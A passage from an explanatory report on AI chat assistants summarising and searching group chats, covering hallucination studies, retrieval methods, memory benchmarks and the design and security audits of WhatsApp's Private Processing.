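Neither score is enough alone. "There is a dinner on Friday" is 100% faithful but covers only one point in four. Copying out all six messages would score perfectly on both measures but save Eli no time, so Min and Song also scored conciseness.

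The results depend on how the scorer divides the summary into claims. "Dev suggested a noodle bar" can be split into two claims, that somebody suggested it and that it was Dev. The first is true, so splitting the sentence would raise the bad summary's faithfulness to 3/6, or 50%. Giving every point the same weight is also questionable. Omitting Dev's request lowers coverage by 25 percentage points, as much as omitting the day, although another friend could remind Eli of the day and perhaps nobody else has a speaker.

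Older automatic scores compare a summary with one written by a person, rather than checking its claims. ROUGE counts the words and phrases the two share, and BERTScore estimates how close their words are in meaning. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that BERTScore and a common version of ROUGE penalise paraphrasing more than leaving out a speaker or naming the wrong one. Replacing "Chloe" with "Dev", for example, changes only one word. The study instead reconstructs each speaker's contribution from the summary and compares it with what that person said.

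Kirstein and colleagues' results also show that ROUGE can give worse summaries higher scores. Their staged summaries contained fewer inventions and omissions than GPT-4o's one-step summaries, but scored about 23 on one ROUGE measure, compared with 38 for the one-step summaries.

### Error rates in recent studies

In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), trained human annotators checked 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The summaries were written by Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024. The annotators found at least one hallucination, here meaning anything invented, distorted or credited to the wrong speaker, in 70.3% of them. About 30% of the summaries skipped an entire turn of the conversation, usually one in the middle, and 21% stated as fact something a speaker had only said, much as the bad summary does with Ben's offer to pay.

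A summary counted in the 70.3% figure could still be useful, because the annotators were strict and most kinds of error affected one sentence on average. Even a plausible reason that the model had added for a speaker's request counted as an error. The conversations had only two speakers, so the study didn't measure how often a model mixes up speakers in a group of five. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but there are more chances for error in a group chat.

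Ramnath and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and GPT-5 scored 67% at detecting whether a summary contained a hallucination, where guessing would score 50%. Both were close to the guessing score at detecting changes of meaning. These results are a reason to be cautious about error rates judged by a model.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to test meeting assistants at Microsoft. The assistants answered questions about a meeting instead of summarising it, but they too had to report what several people had said. The 20 transcripts came from product-design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions, and each had 4 to 105 speakers. An automated system wrote questions that a participant might ask, learned which kinds led to poor answers and asked more of those.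 An answer failed if the judge, based on GPT-5.2, gave it 3 or less out of 5 for either faithfulness or completeness.

GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. Ordinary questions would produce fewer failures, because the system was searching for difficult ones. In a comparison on five transcripts, 7.1% of the questions found by the search produced failures, compared with 2.9% when the kinds of question were chosen at random. The judge was reasonably accurate on a separate set of answers, catching 81% of the failures. But its accuracy was measured against another language model's ratings, which the researchers checked against the transcripts.

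The most common failure, at 27%, was a paraphrase that sounded more confident than the speaker had been. Another 16% of failures named the wrong speaker. GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models, stood out for making up tasks that nobody had agreed to. A bot with that fault might tell Eli to bring drinks even if Eli never offered to.

Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, directly tested whether systems assign tasks to the right person. The researchers work at Otter.ai, which makes a meeting notetaker. They generated artificial meetings from a record of who had agreed to do what, so they could check many results against known answers. On 238 meetings, a system built on GPT-5.5 and other OpenAI models named the right person for 48.5% of tasks when it had only the audio, and for 69.0% when it also had earlier meetings, emails, slides and samples of each speaker's voice.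 Under a stricter rule that required the exact name, a Gemini 3 system rose from 6.9% to 63.0%.

These rates are probably too pessimistic for a chat. The OpenAI system had only the audio, and it turned a participant called Devon Ashby into "Bevan". A bot can avoid that mistake when the app supplies the sender's name as text. The app also records that Dev wrote the message about the speaker, but the bot still has to work out that the job is Eli's. If Dev had written "can someone bring the speaker?" and Ben had answered "on it", the bot would also need to connect those two messages.

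### Apple's notification summaries

The most publicised errors of this kind came from Apple's notification summaries, which arrived with iOS 18.1 and use a language model to condense the alerts on a phone. In December 2024 the feature condensed a BBC alert to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted. Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American health-insurance executive, had not shot himself. Willison also recorded that the feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "Netanyahu arrested".

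The BBC complained to Apple that month. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reports that the false headlines had appeared beside the BBC's logo, so readers could easily mistake them for the broadcaster's own words. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, also called for changes.

In January 2025, Apple switched off AI-generated notification summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, as The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reported. Apple kept the summaries for other apps, including those for personal messages, but put them in italics to set them apart from ordinary notifications and added a warning that they might contain mistakes. Silicon Republic noted that users could also turn them off for a single app from the lock screen.

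The case is weak evidence about how often a bot like Kai would fail. Willison understood that Apple's summaries came from a model with about 3 billion parameters running on the phone, which is much smaller than the models in data centres. The reports also give examples of errors without counting the summaries that were correct. The BBC's complaint about the logo applies more directly to chats, because a bullet point that reads "Ben: paying for everyone" puts the bot's mistake under Ben's name. The BBC could see the false headline and object, but Ben wouldn't see the mistake because Eli's panel is private.

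### Slang, images and irony

Friends' chats differ from the meetings in most of these studies. *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (2025) collected 355,641 messages from university students in Singapore, mainly users of Telegram and WhatsApp. The average message was 4.3 words, and half had three words or fewer. The researchers had asked for chats that mix languages, so the collection isn't typical of every group. Still, very short messages, like the "ok same time" that settles Eli's plans for the evening, are common in texting and depend heavily on earlier messages.

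Informal talk seems harder for models to summarise. Khairy and colleagues found that all three of their assistants failed at least twice as often on product-design meetings as on parliamentary sessions. People in the design meetings changed topic quickly, whereas people in parliament take turns and speak in full sentences. A chat among friends is even less structured, so the error rate there could well be higher. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, also lists informal language and overlapping topics as difficulties in summarising conversations.

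None of these studies reports an error rate for irony. Ramnath and colleagues counted misread idioms as changes of meaning, but didn't give a separate figure for them. Ben's joke is easy to recognise because he wrote "lol". If he had written "sure, my treat as always", and the joke was that he never pays, nothing in the six messages would show that he was joking. A bot could add a few words and write "Ben offered to pay, possibly as a joke", which would be accurate whether or not he meant it.

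Many current models can read a photo, but only if the software sends it to them along with the text. Suppose Chloe had answered Ana with a photo of the "closed" sign on Luca's door and another of the noodle bar's menu. A bot that received only text would have only the invitation to Luca's and Ana's "ok same time", and would report the old plan as settled. All the error rates above come from text or speech, so they don't show how well a bot handles photos, stickers or memes.

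Models are improving, and one as good as today's best would probably summarise Eli's six messages correctly. This research did not test whether it would do as well with 300 messages of in-jokes and screenshots. WhatsApp recommends using its summaries to get an idea of what is happening before reading the messages. That is sensible for casual chat, since a rough idea is enough for Eli to decide whether to open the conversation now or after work. Before setting out on Friday, Eli should still check the place and time in the messages themselves.

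## How a bot finds mentions and details in a long chat

Suppose Eli skips the summary and asks the bot, "Where are we meeting on Friday?" The software can put the whole chat into the model's context window, or it can first pick out the messages that seem relevant and send only those, a step called retrieval. Meta hasn't said which method Kai would use.

### Sending the whole chat or part of it

With six messages, the obvious choice is to send the model the whole chat, and that would work for many real groups too. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 real Chinese group chats whose members shared an AI assistant. The chats averaged about 1,600 messages and 98,500 tokens. The longest had almost 973,000 tokens, close to the limit of a model that accepts a million. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) argues that a user's first 150 conversations don't need retrieval-augmented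 generation (RAG), which means answering from retrieved text.

The main argument for retrieval is cost. Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-terra 2,395 questions and requests. Sending the whole chat each time cost $260, while sending only the 20 best matches by meaning cost $55. On questions about the chat's history, the model recovered 57% of the expected facts from the whole chat and 53% from the matches.

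Which method gives better answers also depends on the model. As with summaries, a shorter input can help a weak one. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared giving a model the full history with letting one of four memory tools choose what it read. They used invented workplace chats of about a million tokens per project. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 73% with the full history, but only 52% to 59% with the tools. GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, scored 37% with the full history and up to 43% with the tools.

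### Retrieval step by step

The software first splits the chat into pieces, either single messages or windows of several neighbouring messages. In *ContextFact* (2026), on questions about one fact, windows led to more correct answers than single messages did, however much text the model received. For example, a window could keep Ana's reply "ok same time" next to the proposal she is accepting.

Next, the software indexes the pieces. A word index lists the messages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. For searches by meaning, a separate model turns each message into a vector, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

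When Eli asks the question, the software compares it with the index. BM25, a standard method for matching words, gives rare words more weight than common ones. Eli's question shares only the word "Friday" with Ana's invitation and Chloe's objection, and no words with "ok same time".

Matching by meaning usually relies on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

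cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

Here q is the question's vector and m is a message's. To get q · m, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. The length ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q. The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose Eli's question has the made-up vector (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

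| Message | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Dinner Friday at Luca's, 7?" | (4, 3) | (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 | 0.96 |
| Chloe: "Luca's is closed Friday. Noodle bar?" | (12, 5) | (3×12 + 4×5) / (5×13) = 56/65 | 0.86 |
| Ana: "ok same time" | (1, 0) | (3×1 + 4×0) / (5×1) = 3/5 | 0.60 |

Chloe's vector is the longest, but dividing by the lengths removes that advantage.

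Finally, the software ranks the messages and gives the model the best ones along with the question. A simple version in *MoM* (2026) takes the 12 messages with the highest cosine similarity and presents them as dated lines.

Matching words sometimes works better than matching by meaning. On *GroupMemBench*, a test built from invented workplace chats, word matching with BM25 led to 43% correct answers, compared with 38% for matching by meaning with vectors. *Cognis* (2026) combines the two, because word matching finds recurring names and vectors find related meanings. But in *Propose, Verify, Commit* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a combination scored 44% on *GroupMemBench*, slightly below the 46% for BM25 alone.

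### Why the best match can be out of date

Ana's invitation matches Eli's question best, but a bot that received only that message would send Eli to Luca's. As with the summary, the bot also needs Chloe's proposal and Ana's reply, "ok same time". In a chat with years of dinner plans, dozens of old invitations could rank above those two messages.

Real vectors have this problem too. According to *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a message that contradicts an earlier one has, on average, a higher cosine similarity to it than a rephrasing does. For example, "Dinner at 7" and "Dinner at 8" differ by one character, whereas "let's eat around seven" repeats the original plan in different words. The bot therefore can't tell from a similarity score whether a message repeats a plan or changes it.

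In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured the effect with facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Moving the newer of the two best matches to the top put the current version first 93% of the time, up from 46%. However, one of the two models answering from the five best matches fell from 56% to 33% correct. Its input still included the old and new versions together, without dates. Listing the same statements in reverse order turned that loss into a gain, so the model was sensitive to their position.

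Showing the year of each statement worked much better and raised that model's score to 96%, even with the original ranking. Chat apps already record when each message arrived, so a bot like Kai could easily do the same. But Murshed used complete sentences, and the newest statement was always the current one. In Eli's chat, the newest message about the dinner is Ben's offer to pay, which doesn't name a place.

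Answers can also go wrong for reasons other than ranking. *SAGE* (2026) traced the causes of 72 wrong answers on a test of conversations with an assistant. In 27 cases the search couldn't reach the needed information, and in another 27 it ranked that information too low. In the other 18 the model had the information but still answered wrongly, sometimes by repeating an old value even though the newer one ranked higher.

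### Using neighbouring messages, time and replies

People often settle a plan within a few hours, so a message that matches the question may be close to the others the bot needs. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a word search and finds periods in which several matches on one topic fall close together. The system then searches all the messages from those periods, plus 12 hours on either side. On *GroupMemBench*, this raised the share of key messages found from 57% to 73%. In Eli's chat, the invitation would lead the bot to Chloe's proposal and Ana's reply, even though "ok same time" shares no words with the question.

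The system also puts the messages in time order and labels the links between them. One label marks a message that changes an earlier one, and another marks a message that answers or supports it. Chloe's proposal would be labeled as changing the place in the invitation, and Ana's "ok same time" as supporting the proposal. In a test by Guo, Tao and colleagues, adding these links to messages already in time order improved a model's accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points.

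Lu and colleagues' system creates such links as messages arrive. In their example, a review is planned for 3 pm and Alice later writes "4 pm instead". The system records that 4 pm replaces 3 pm but keeps the old time in case someone asks about the original plan. It stores a reminder about the review's checklist separately, because two messages on the same topic don't necessarily contradict each other. Accuracy on *GroupMemBench* fell from 68% to 63% when the system had no access to these histories of changes. Limiting the system to one round of searching lowered accuracy to 60%.

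This approach requires more calls to the model and a record kept between questions. A bot that stores nothing would have to work out the links again for each question. WABetaInfo reports that WhatsApp's Side Chat stores nothing.

### Mentions and indirect references

An ordinary text search is enough to find messages that tag Eli, such as Dev's request for the speaker. Matching by meaning could work less well here, because a vector doesn't preserve exact spelling. Lu and colleagues gave their system a separate tool for finding exact phrases.

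Amonimo's example, "same spot as last time", is harder because the bot has to search for the earlier meeting and check whether the group changed the plan beforehand. "Last time" might mean the last dinner or the last time everyone met. If the friends arranged that meeting by phone, the chat may not contain the answer.

Even slightly shortening names makes retrieval worse. When Murshed replaced full names in later statements with short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the share of tests in which cosine similarity ranked the current fact first fell from 46% to 11%. The short forms didn't include pronouns or phrases as vague as "same spot".

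People can also use the same word for different things. In an example from *GroupMemBench*, "token" means a unit of text to one colleague and a login credential to another. No system in the original study answered more than 38% of such questions correctly, and scores were generally below 40% even when the search had found the right message. A bot in a group chat of friends might have the same trouble with "the usual place" if two of them usually meet somewhere different from the rest of the group.

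### Answering a question and sending a reminder

Based on how Social Media Today and Adam Lobo TV describe Kai, Eli would ask the bot where to go and it would answer. Neither source says Kai would alert Eli on Friday afternoon.

To send a reminder unprompted, the bot would have to follow the chat continuously, decide when a plan was final, schedule an alert, and change the alert if the plan changed. In one chat that Hu, Zhang and colleagues studied, a travel group planned to leave on 1 May, and a member asked the assistant to send a reminder about payments on departure day. The group then moved the trip to 30 April. A reminder still set for 1 May would have arrived a day late. A bot that answers only when asked can check the latest messages before it replies.

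### How well current systems answer

The most relevant tests use conversations with several speakers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues used real chats and scored each answer by the share of expected facts it contained. Hu, Chen and colleagues used invented workplace chats that average about 10,000 messages per project. *GroupMemBench* has 120,000 invented messages across four industries. It includes only questions that a basic retrieval system failed to answer, so its scores are low by design.

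In the table, "combined" means that the answer requires several messages, and "changed" that an earlier fact or rule is out of date.

| Test and system | Single facts | Combined facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5.6-terra, whole chat | 69% | 44% | 38% |
| The same model, 20 best matches by word | 68% | 38% | 31% |
| The same model, 20 best matches by meaning | 65% | 37% | 36% |
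| Hu, Chen and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash, whole history | 98% | 27% | 100% |
| The same test, system of Lu and colleagues | 97% | 75% | 97% |
| *GroupMemBench*: system of Guo, Tao and colleagues with GPT-5.5 | No separate score | 71% | 39% |
| *GroupMemBench*: system of Lu and colleagues | No separate score | 75% | 47% |

Systems find single facts much more reliably than they combine several. When Hu, Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only the messages it needed, its score on questions that required combining facts rose from 27% to 88%, so most of its errors came from failing to find those messages. Many of the questions drew on several group chats, and average accuracy fell from 55% for questions about one group to 20% for questions about three. A bot that reads only one group would avoid that difficulty.

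The results for changed facts vary more, partly because the questions differ. The 100% score comes from multiple-choice questions about which workplace rule now applies. In the real chats, the model had to write its own answer, and nothing in the question indicated that anything had changed. Eli's question about Friday is like this.

*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) comes closest to a chat among friends. Owolabi works at Meta but did this research independently. The test has 43 invented groups of friends, relatives, neighbours and hobbyists, with 4 to 30 members and about 170 messages per group. GPT-4o-mini, chosen because it is a weak model, scored 37% when given the whole chat and 35% with retrieval. On questions about how someone's preferences had changed, it scored 28% and 24% respectively.

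To check that the questions had answers, Owolabi gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full text of the chats, and it scored 95%. That score is probably inflated, because the same model had written the chats and its score partly determined which groups stayed in the test. Still, a strong model can evidently answer most questions about a short group chat.

Older tests are easier because they have fewer speakers. LoCoMo, from 2024, uses conversations between two people. LongMemEval has 500 questions about one user's chats with an assistant, with about 115,000 tokens of history. *Eywa* (2026) reports 88% on LongMemEval overall and 96% on its questions about changed facts. Those questions involve one person correcting an earlier statement, which is simpler to follow than five friends revising a plan.

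A bot may fail to use a fact even when it can state it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also tested requests such as "post a reminder on ticket booking and travel costs", where a good reply depended on facts in the chat. The best memory system recovered 62% of facts, compared with 57% for GPT-5.6-terra given the whole chat, but it scored 25% on these requests, compared with 43% for GPT-5.6-terra. Across the six memory systems, the model had received 64% of the facts missing from replies but hadn't used them. A bot might therefore tell Eli that dinner is at the noodle bar, then draft a message telling a friend it's at Luca's.

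### When the chat holds no answer

If Eli asks whether the noodle bar takes cards, the bot should say that it can't find this in the chat. *CALM* (2026) instructs its model not to guess personal details and to say explicitly when the information is unavailable. *MemFail* (2026) tests for a related mistake, in which a model has no information about the person it is asked about and answers with someone else's details. For example, if Eli asks what Chloe is bringing on Friday, the bot shouldn't base its answer on Dev's request for a speaker.

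A useful test of a chat bot has to report both overall accuracy and how often the bot correctly declines unanswerable questions, because a system can score well on unanswerable questions by finding very little. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, a memory tool called MemOS correctly declined 96% of the unanswerable questions on *GroupMemBench*, but its overall accuracy was only 20%. Their own system correctly declined 79% and reached 68% overall. They attribute the lower rate of declining to their system's design, which keeps searching before it gives up.

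Giving a model more text may make it less likely to decline questions it can't answer. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four models on patients' medical histories. They handled 15% of the unanswerable questions correctly when given the full history and 34% when given text selected by a search by meaning. Both scores are poor, and medical records differ from group chats. Models can also decline too often. Llama 4 Scout answered only 37% of Hu, Chen and colleagues' combined-fact questions even when given the right messages, often because it refused when the evidence seemed fragmented.

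A failed search doesn't prove that the chat lacks the answer, so "I couldn't find a place for Friday" is safer than "The group hasn't chosen a place" unless the model has read all the relevant messages. If nobody had replied to Chloe's suggestion, the second answer would be correct, and the bot should tell Eli that Luca's is closed, Chloe proposed the noodle bar, and nobody has agreed to it yet.

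## Who can read the messages the bot reads

A bot can summarise or search a group's messages only if it receives them in readable form, but end-to-end encryption is meant to stop the company that runs the app from reading them. Most large language models run on servers, and whoever operates the server can normally see what people send to the model. If Eli and the friends used WhatsApp and Eli's phone sent the decrypted chat to an ordinary Meta server, Meta could read all six messages.

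The encryption would still have worked in that case. It protects messages from the company that carries them, but it can't stop a member from passing them on, and Eli could just as easily send someone a screenshot. With the bot, though, Eli would be giving the friends' messages to the company the encryption is meant to keep out.

### Encryption on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram

| App | End-to-end encryption | Can Meta read an ordinary group chat? |
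|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | On by default since 2016 | No |
| Messenger | On by default for one-to-one chats since December 2023 | Unclear |
| Instagram | None since 8 May 2026 | Yes |

Messenger's position is the hardest to establish because it is unclear whether Meta now encrypts group chats end-to-end by default. In *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023), Meta promised that nobody, including Meta, could see a message unless a user reported it. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, default encryption at first covered only one-to-one chats and calls, with groups to follow.

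Facebook has since deleted a passage about Messenger's default encryption from its guidelines for law enforcement, along with the explanation that it couldn't hand over the readable content of encrypted chats (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook removes clarification of default encryption of messages*). This removed one of the few places where outsiders could check what the encryption covers, but it doesn't show that Meta weakened the encryption.

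Instagram introduced optional end-to-end encryption in 2023. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would withdraw the option because "very few people were opting in". Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, replied that the option was off by default and available only in some regions, so low use was to be expected whatever people wanted. The Global Encryption Coalition, whose members include Mozilla, argued that low use was a reason to turn the encryption on for everyone, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*.

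There is also a safety argument for removing Instagram's encryption. *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Brian Long, who runs a security training company, as saying that safety teams can't warn people about scams in messages they can't read. Sifaoui cites an internal Meta projection that default encryption could reduce the company's reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse cases by about 65%. That figure is for encryption that everyone uses, so if very few people had turned on Instagram's version, removing it can only have made a small difference to safety.

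For the same reason, most Instagram users' chats had never been end-to-end encrypted, so they weren't affected on 8 May. The change affected people who had turned encryption on. Help Net Security noted that Meta hadn't explained what would happen to encrypted chats those users didn't download.

### One question's route through Private Processing

On WhatsApp, Meta tries to reconcile AI with encryption through a system called Private Processing. Meta outlined it in an engineering post in April 2025 and described it in detail in a white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised in October 2026). Meta has announced that Private Processing will protect Side Chat, but both documents cover the system in general, so Side Chat may differ in some respects. Suppose Eli's friends use WhatsApp, and Eli opens Side Chat and asks, "Where are we meeting on Friday?"

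Eli's phone first obtains an anonymous credential, a digital token that shows a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app. Meta issues the token, but a technique called blinding prevents the company from recognising it when the phone uses it, so the token does not reveal Eli's identity to Meta.

The phone then contacts Meta through a relay server run by the internet company Fastly. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the request. It removes the address before forwarding the request, so Meta can't tell whose phone sent it. Someone at Meta who had tampered with one server therefore couldn't steer Eli's request to it. The phone also gets the encryption keys for this step through Fastly, because if Meta supplied them directly, it could give Eli a unique key and use it to recognise the request.

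A Meta gateway passes the request to a confidential virtual machine, an isolated computer inside one of Meta's servers. The server's AMD processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server can't obtain. This sealed environment protects the chat from other software on the server and from Meta's administrators, who can't log in to it.

Before sending any messages, the phone checks which software is running on the server. The processor's security chip signs a report containing a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The phone verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with a record signed by Cloudflare, another internet company. The report must also include a random number the phone just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report. If any check fails, the phone doesn't send the messages.

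This check protects the chat from a Meta insider who installs software that secretly copies messages. Such software would have a different fingerprint, and the phone would reject it unless Cloudflare had signed a record of it. Meta could submit the altered software to Cloudflare, but that would be hard to hide, because it would leave a public entry and Meta has promised to release the software behind such entries to researchers.

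Once the checks succeed, the phone and the virtual machine set up an encrypted session with temporary keys that only they hold. The phone then sends Eli's question and the messages through Fastly and Meta's gateway, which can't read them. Inside the sealed environment, a program called the orchestrator passes the text to the language model, which runs in another virtual machine that the orchestrator has checked in the same way. The answer returns to Eli's phone encrypted.

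The system keeps no access to the messages after it answers. The orchestrator has no database, and the model's working memory lasts only as long as the request, so the phone has to send the earlier conversation again if Eli asks a follow-up question. Anyone who breaks into the server later won't find the messages there.

Users can check part of this themselves. WhatsApp can record what the phone sent, what it received and the results of the software check, and Eli can export the record as a file. The recording is off by default, so Eli would have to turn it on beforehand.

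*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), an audit of WhatsApp's message summaries, shows what such a request can contain. The phone sent the text of each message, its type and the sender's display name, along with a random request number and the user's country setting. It didn't send photos, videos or voice messages, and only the Android app sent the captions of photos and videos. If Chloe had sent only a photo of the "closed" sign on Luca's door, the summary would have left it out. The summaries came from Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024.

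### What can still leave the sealed environment

Web search is the clearest exception. If Eli asks whether the noodle bar takes cards, the model may write a search query based on the question and the conversation. That query leaves the sealed environment as readable text and goes to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. So WABetaInfo is only partly right that searches run through Private Processing.

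Meta limits what searches can reveal by allowing at most five queries per question, each up to 100 characters long. Users can see every query. But 100 characters are enough for a person's name and a medical condition, and the name can identify someone even though WhatsApp doesn't link searches to accounts. According to the white paper, Meta prompts the model to include as little information as possible, but a language model may not always follow such instructions.

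Meta may also see Eli's internet address. According to the October 2026 version of the white paper, the relay always hides the address while the system chooses a server, but some features then send their encrypted traffic directly to Meta, which reveals the address. Meta still couldn't read the messages or choose the server for a particular user, but it could learn that someone at that address was using the feature. The white paper doesn't specify whether Side Chat works this way.

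Outsiders can't inspect everything that runs inside the sealed environment. Meta promises researchers access to the programs, but it keeps the language models and their standing instructions private and publishes only their fingerprints. Researchers can tell when Meta changes an instruction, but not what the new one is. A changed instruction couldn't by itself open a route for messages to leave, because the programs control what goes out, but it could affect what the model writes in a search query.

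### What two audits found

Meta commissioned two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to examine Private Processing before WhatsApp launched its summaries. Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote NCC Group's report. Hess, Hussain and colleagues wrote the Trail of Bits report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (2025). Both teams had access to Meta's source code.

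| | NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 115 person-days, first half of 2025 | 12 engineer-weeks, February 2025 |
| High-severity findings | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 14 | 4 |
| Informational | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 21 | 28 |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 0 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 5 | 8 |

heise online's *Writing Help* adds these up to 49 vulnerabilities, but the two lists overlap. Both teams found, for example, that WhatsApp didn't properly check whether a server's AMD firmware had the latest security patches. Hess and colleagues rated this flaw high and Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low. NCC Group's rating takes into account how hard a flaw is to exploit, while Trail of Bits lists difficulty separately. The absence of high ratings in the first column therefore doesn't mean that NCC Group found a safer system.

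Some of the flaws would have defeated the main protections. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded a settings file after taking the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used that file to run code that copied every message, and the phone's check would still have succeeded. The signed report also lacked a fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one server could have reused its report on a fake server indefinitely. NCC Group found that phones got the public encryption key for Meta's gateway from Meta instead of from Fastly, which could have let Meta single out users. Meta fixed all three flaws.

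Two of the high-severity problems Trail of Bits found were only partly fixed when it published its findings. First, the signed report proves that a genuine AMD chip is running the software, but not that the chip is in one of Meta's data centres. Meta now publishes a list of the chips it uses, but outsiders can't confirm where they are. Second, researchers can't rebuild the software from public source code and check that the result matches what Meta runs. They have to analyse the finished programs, which makes a well-hidden flaw harder to find.

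The problems Meta left unfixed were less serious. For example, the system doesn't disguise the length of an answer, so someone watching the encrypted traffic could learn roughly how much the bot wrote. Meta thought this would be difficult to exploit and would reveal very little.

After these reviews, Hess and colleagues reported no sign that Meta could access user data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. Bakos Lang and colleagues were also broadly positive, but said users still have to trust Meta not to hide harmful behaviour in the parts that aren't public and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. Both companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users. In NCC Group's view, users' protection is the damage to those companies' reputations if anyone discovered collusion.

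The audits also left out important parts of the system. Neither team examined Fastly's or Cloudflare's services or the inner workings of the AMD and NVIDIA hardware. Trail of Bits didn't attempt physical attacks, and NCC Group only briefly considered attacks through suppliers. Both audits concerned message summaries in early 2025, more than a year before WhatsApp began testing Side Chat. They are good evidence about the basic design, but they can't show whether Side Chat has introduced new flaws.

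### Attacks on the hardware

Private Processing depends entirely on the processor's security, and researchers have repeatedly broken into sealed environments of this kind. Some attacks exploit flaws in the processor's own software. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have extracted encryption keys from older versions of AMD's software. Updates can fix such flaws, so the phone has to check the software version properly.

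Other attacks require physical access to the machine, for instance to interfere with the chip or its memory. Trail of Bits mentions recently published attacks of this kind on both AMD's technology and Intel's equivalent. AMD doesn't claim to protect fully against them. An attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could forge the chip's reports, and phones might then send messages to an unprotected machine.

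Physical attacks are a particular problem here because Private Processing is supposed to protect messages from Meta, which has physical control of the machines. An outside attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre, but some of Meta's staff work there.

According to Meta's white paper, the NVIDIA graphics processors that run the models don't encrypt their own memory, and when a model is spread over several processors, the data passing between them is also unencrypted. Meta argues that the processors' design and the speed of the connections make this data very hard to intercept. It is considering newer NVIDIA hardware that encrypts the connections.

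Meta acknowledges that sealed environments can be broken, so it also encrypts the main memory, guards its data centres and monitors the servers for tampering. An attacker who broke into one server would see the messages of whichever users happened to reach it, but the relay and anonymous credentials would prevent the attacker from using it to target Eli in particular. Meta says it would consider switching Private Processing off if a serious flaw had no fix.

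The auditors disagree somewhat about how much risk this leaves. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible in practice if a public log identifies the chips in use, because such attacks need special tools, expertise and time. Hess and colleagues wanted stronger safeguards, including seals that would reveal tampering and records of who had handled each chip. A group planning dinner has little to fear from such a difficult attack. The risk is greater for journalists or dissidents, though an attacker might find it easier to hack a group member's phone.

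### Running the model on the phone

Running the model on the phone can avoid most of these problems. Eli's phone already holds the decrypted chat, so the model could read it there without sending the messages anywhere. Eli wouldn't have to rely on Fastly, Cloudflare or the security of a server in Meta's data centre. The bot would also work without an internet connection.

Eli would still have to trust the WhatsApp app, which shows the messages in readable form and whose source code isn't public. The same is true when using Private Processing, or WhatsApp without any AI.

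The main disadvantage of running the model on a phone is that phones have much less memory and computing power than servers. Meta's white paper presents Private Processing as a solution for tasks that phones can't handle. Apple's notification summaries, which ran on the phone, show what can go wrong with a very small model. Older and cheaper phones might not be able to run a useful model at all, and long chats would drain the battery.

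For short summaries, the gap may not be so large. The Llama model that NCC Group found behind WhatsApp's summaries has 8 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up about 4 gigabytes, which some expensive phones could fit in memory. Questions about years of messages are harder, because Min and Song found that small models perform badly on long histories, and a phone would need a long time to process one.

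A bot could also split the work between the phone and a server. The phone could search the chat for messages about Friday and send only the best matches to a model in a sealed environment on the server. On WhatsApp, the phone has to do some of this work because the company's servers don't hold a readable copy of the chat. Sending ten messages instead of ten thousand would expose less if someone broke into the server. But if the phone's search missed Ana's "ok same time", even an excellent model couldn't take it into account.

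### What this means for Kai

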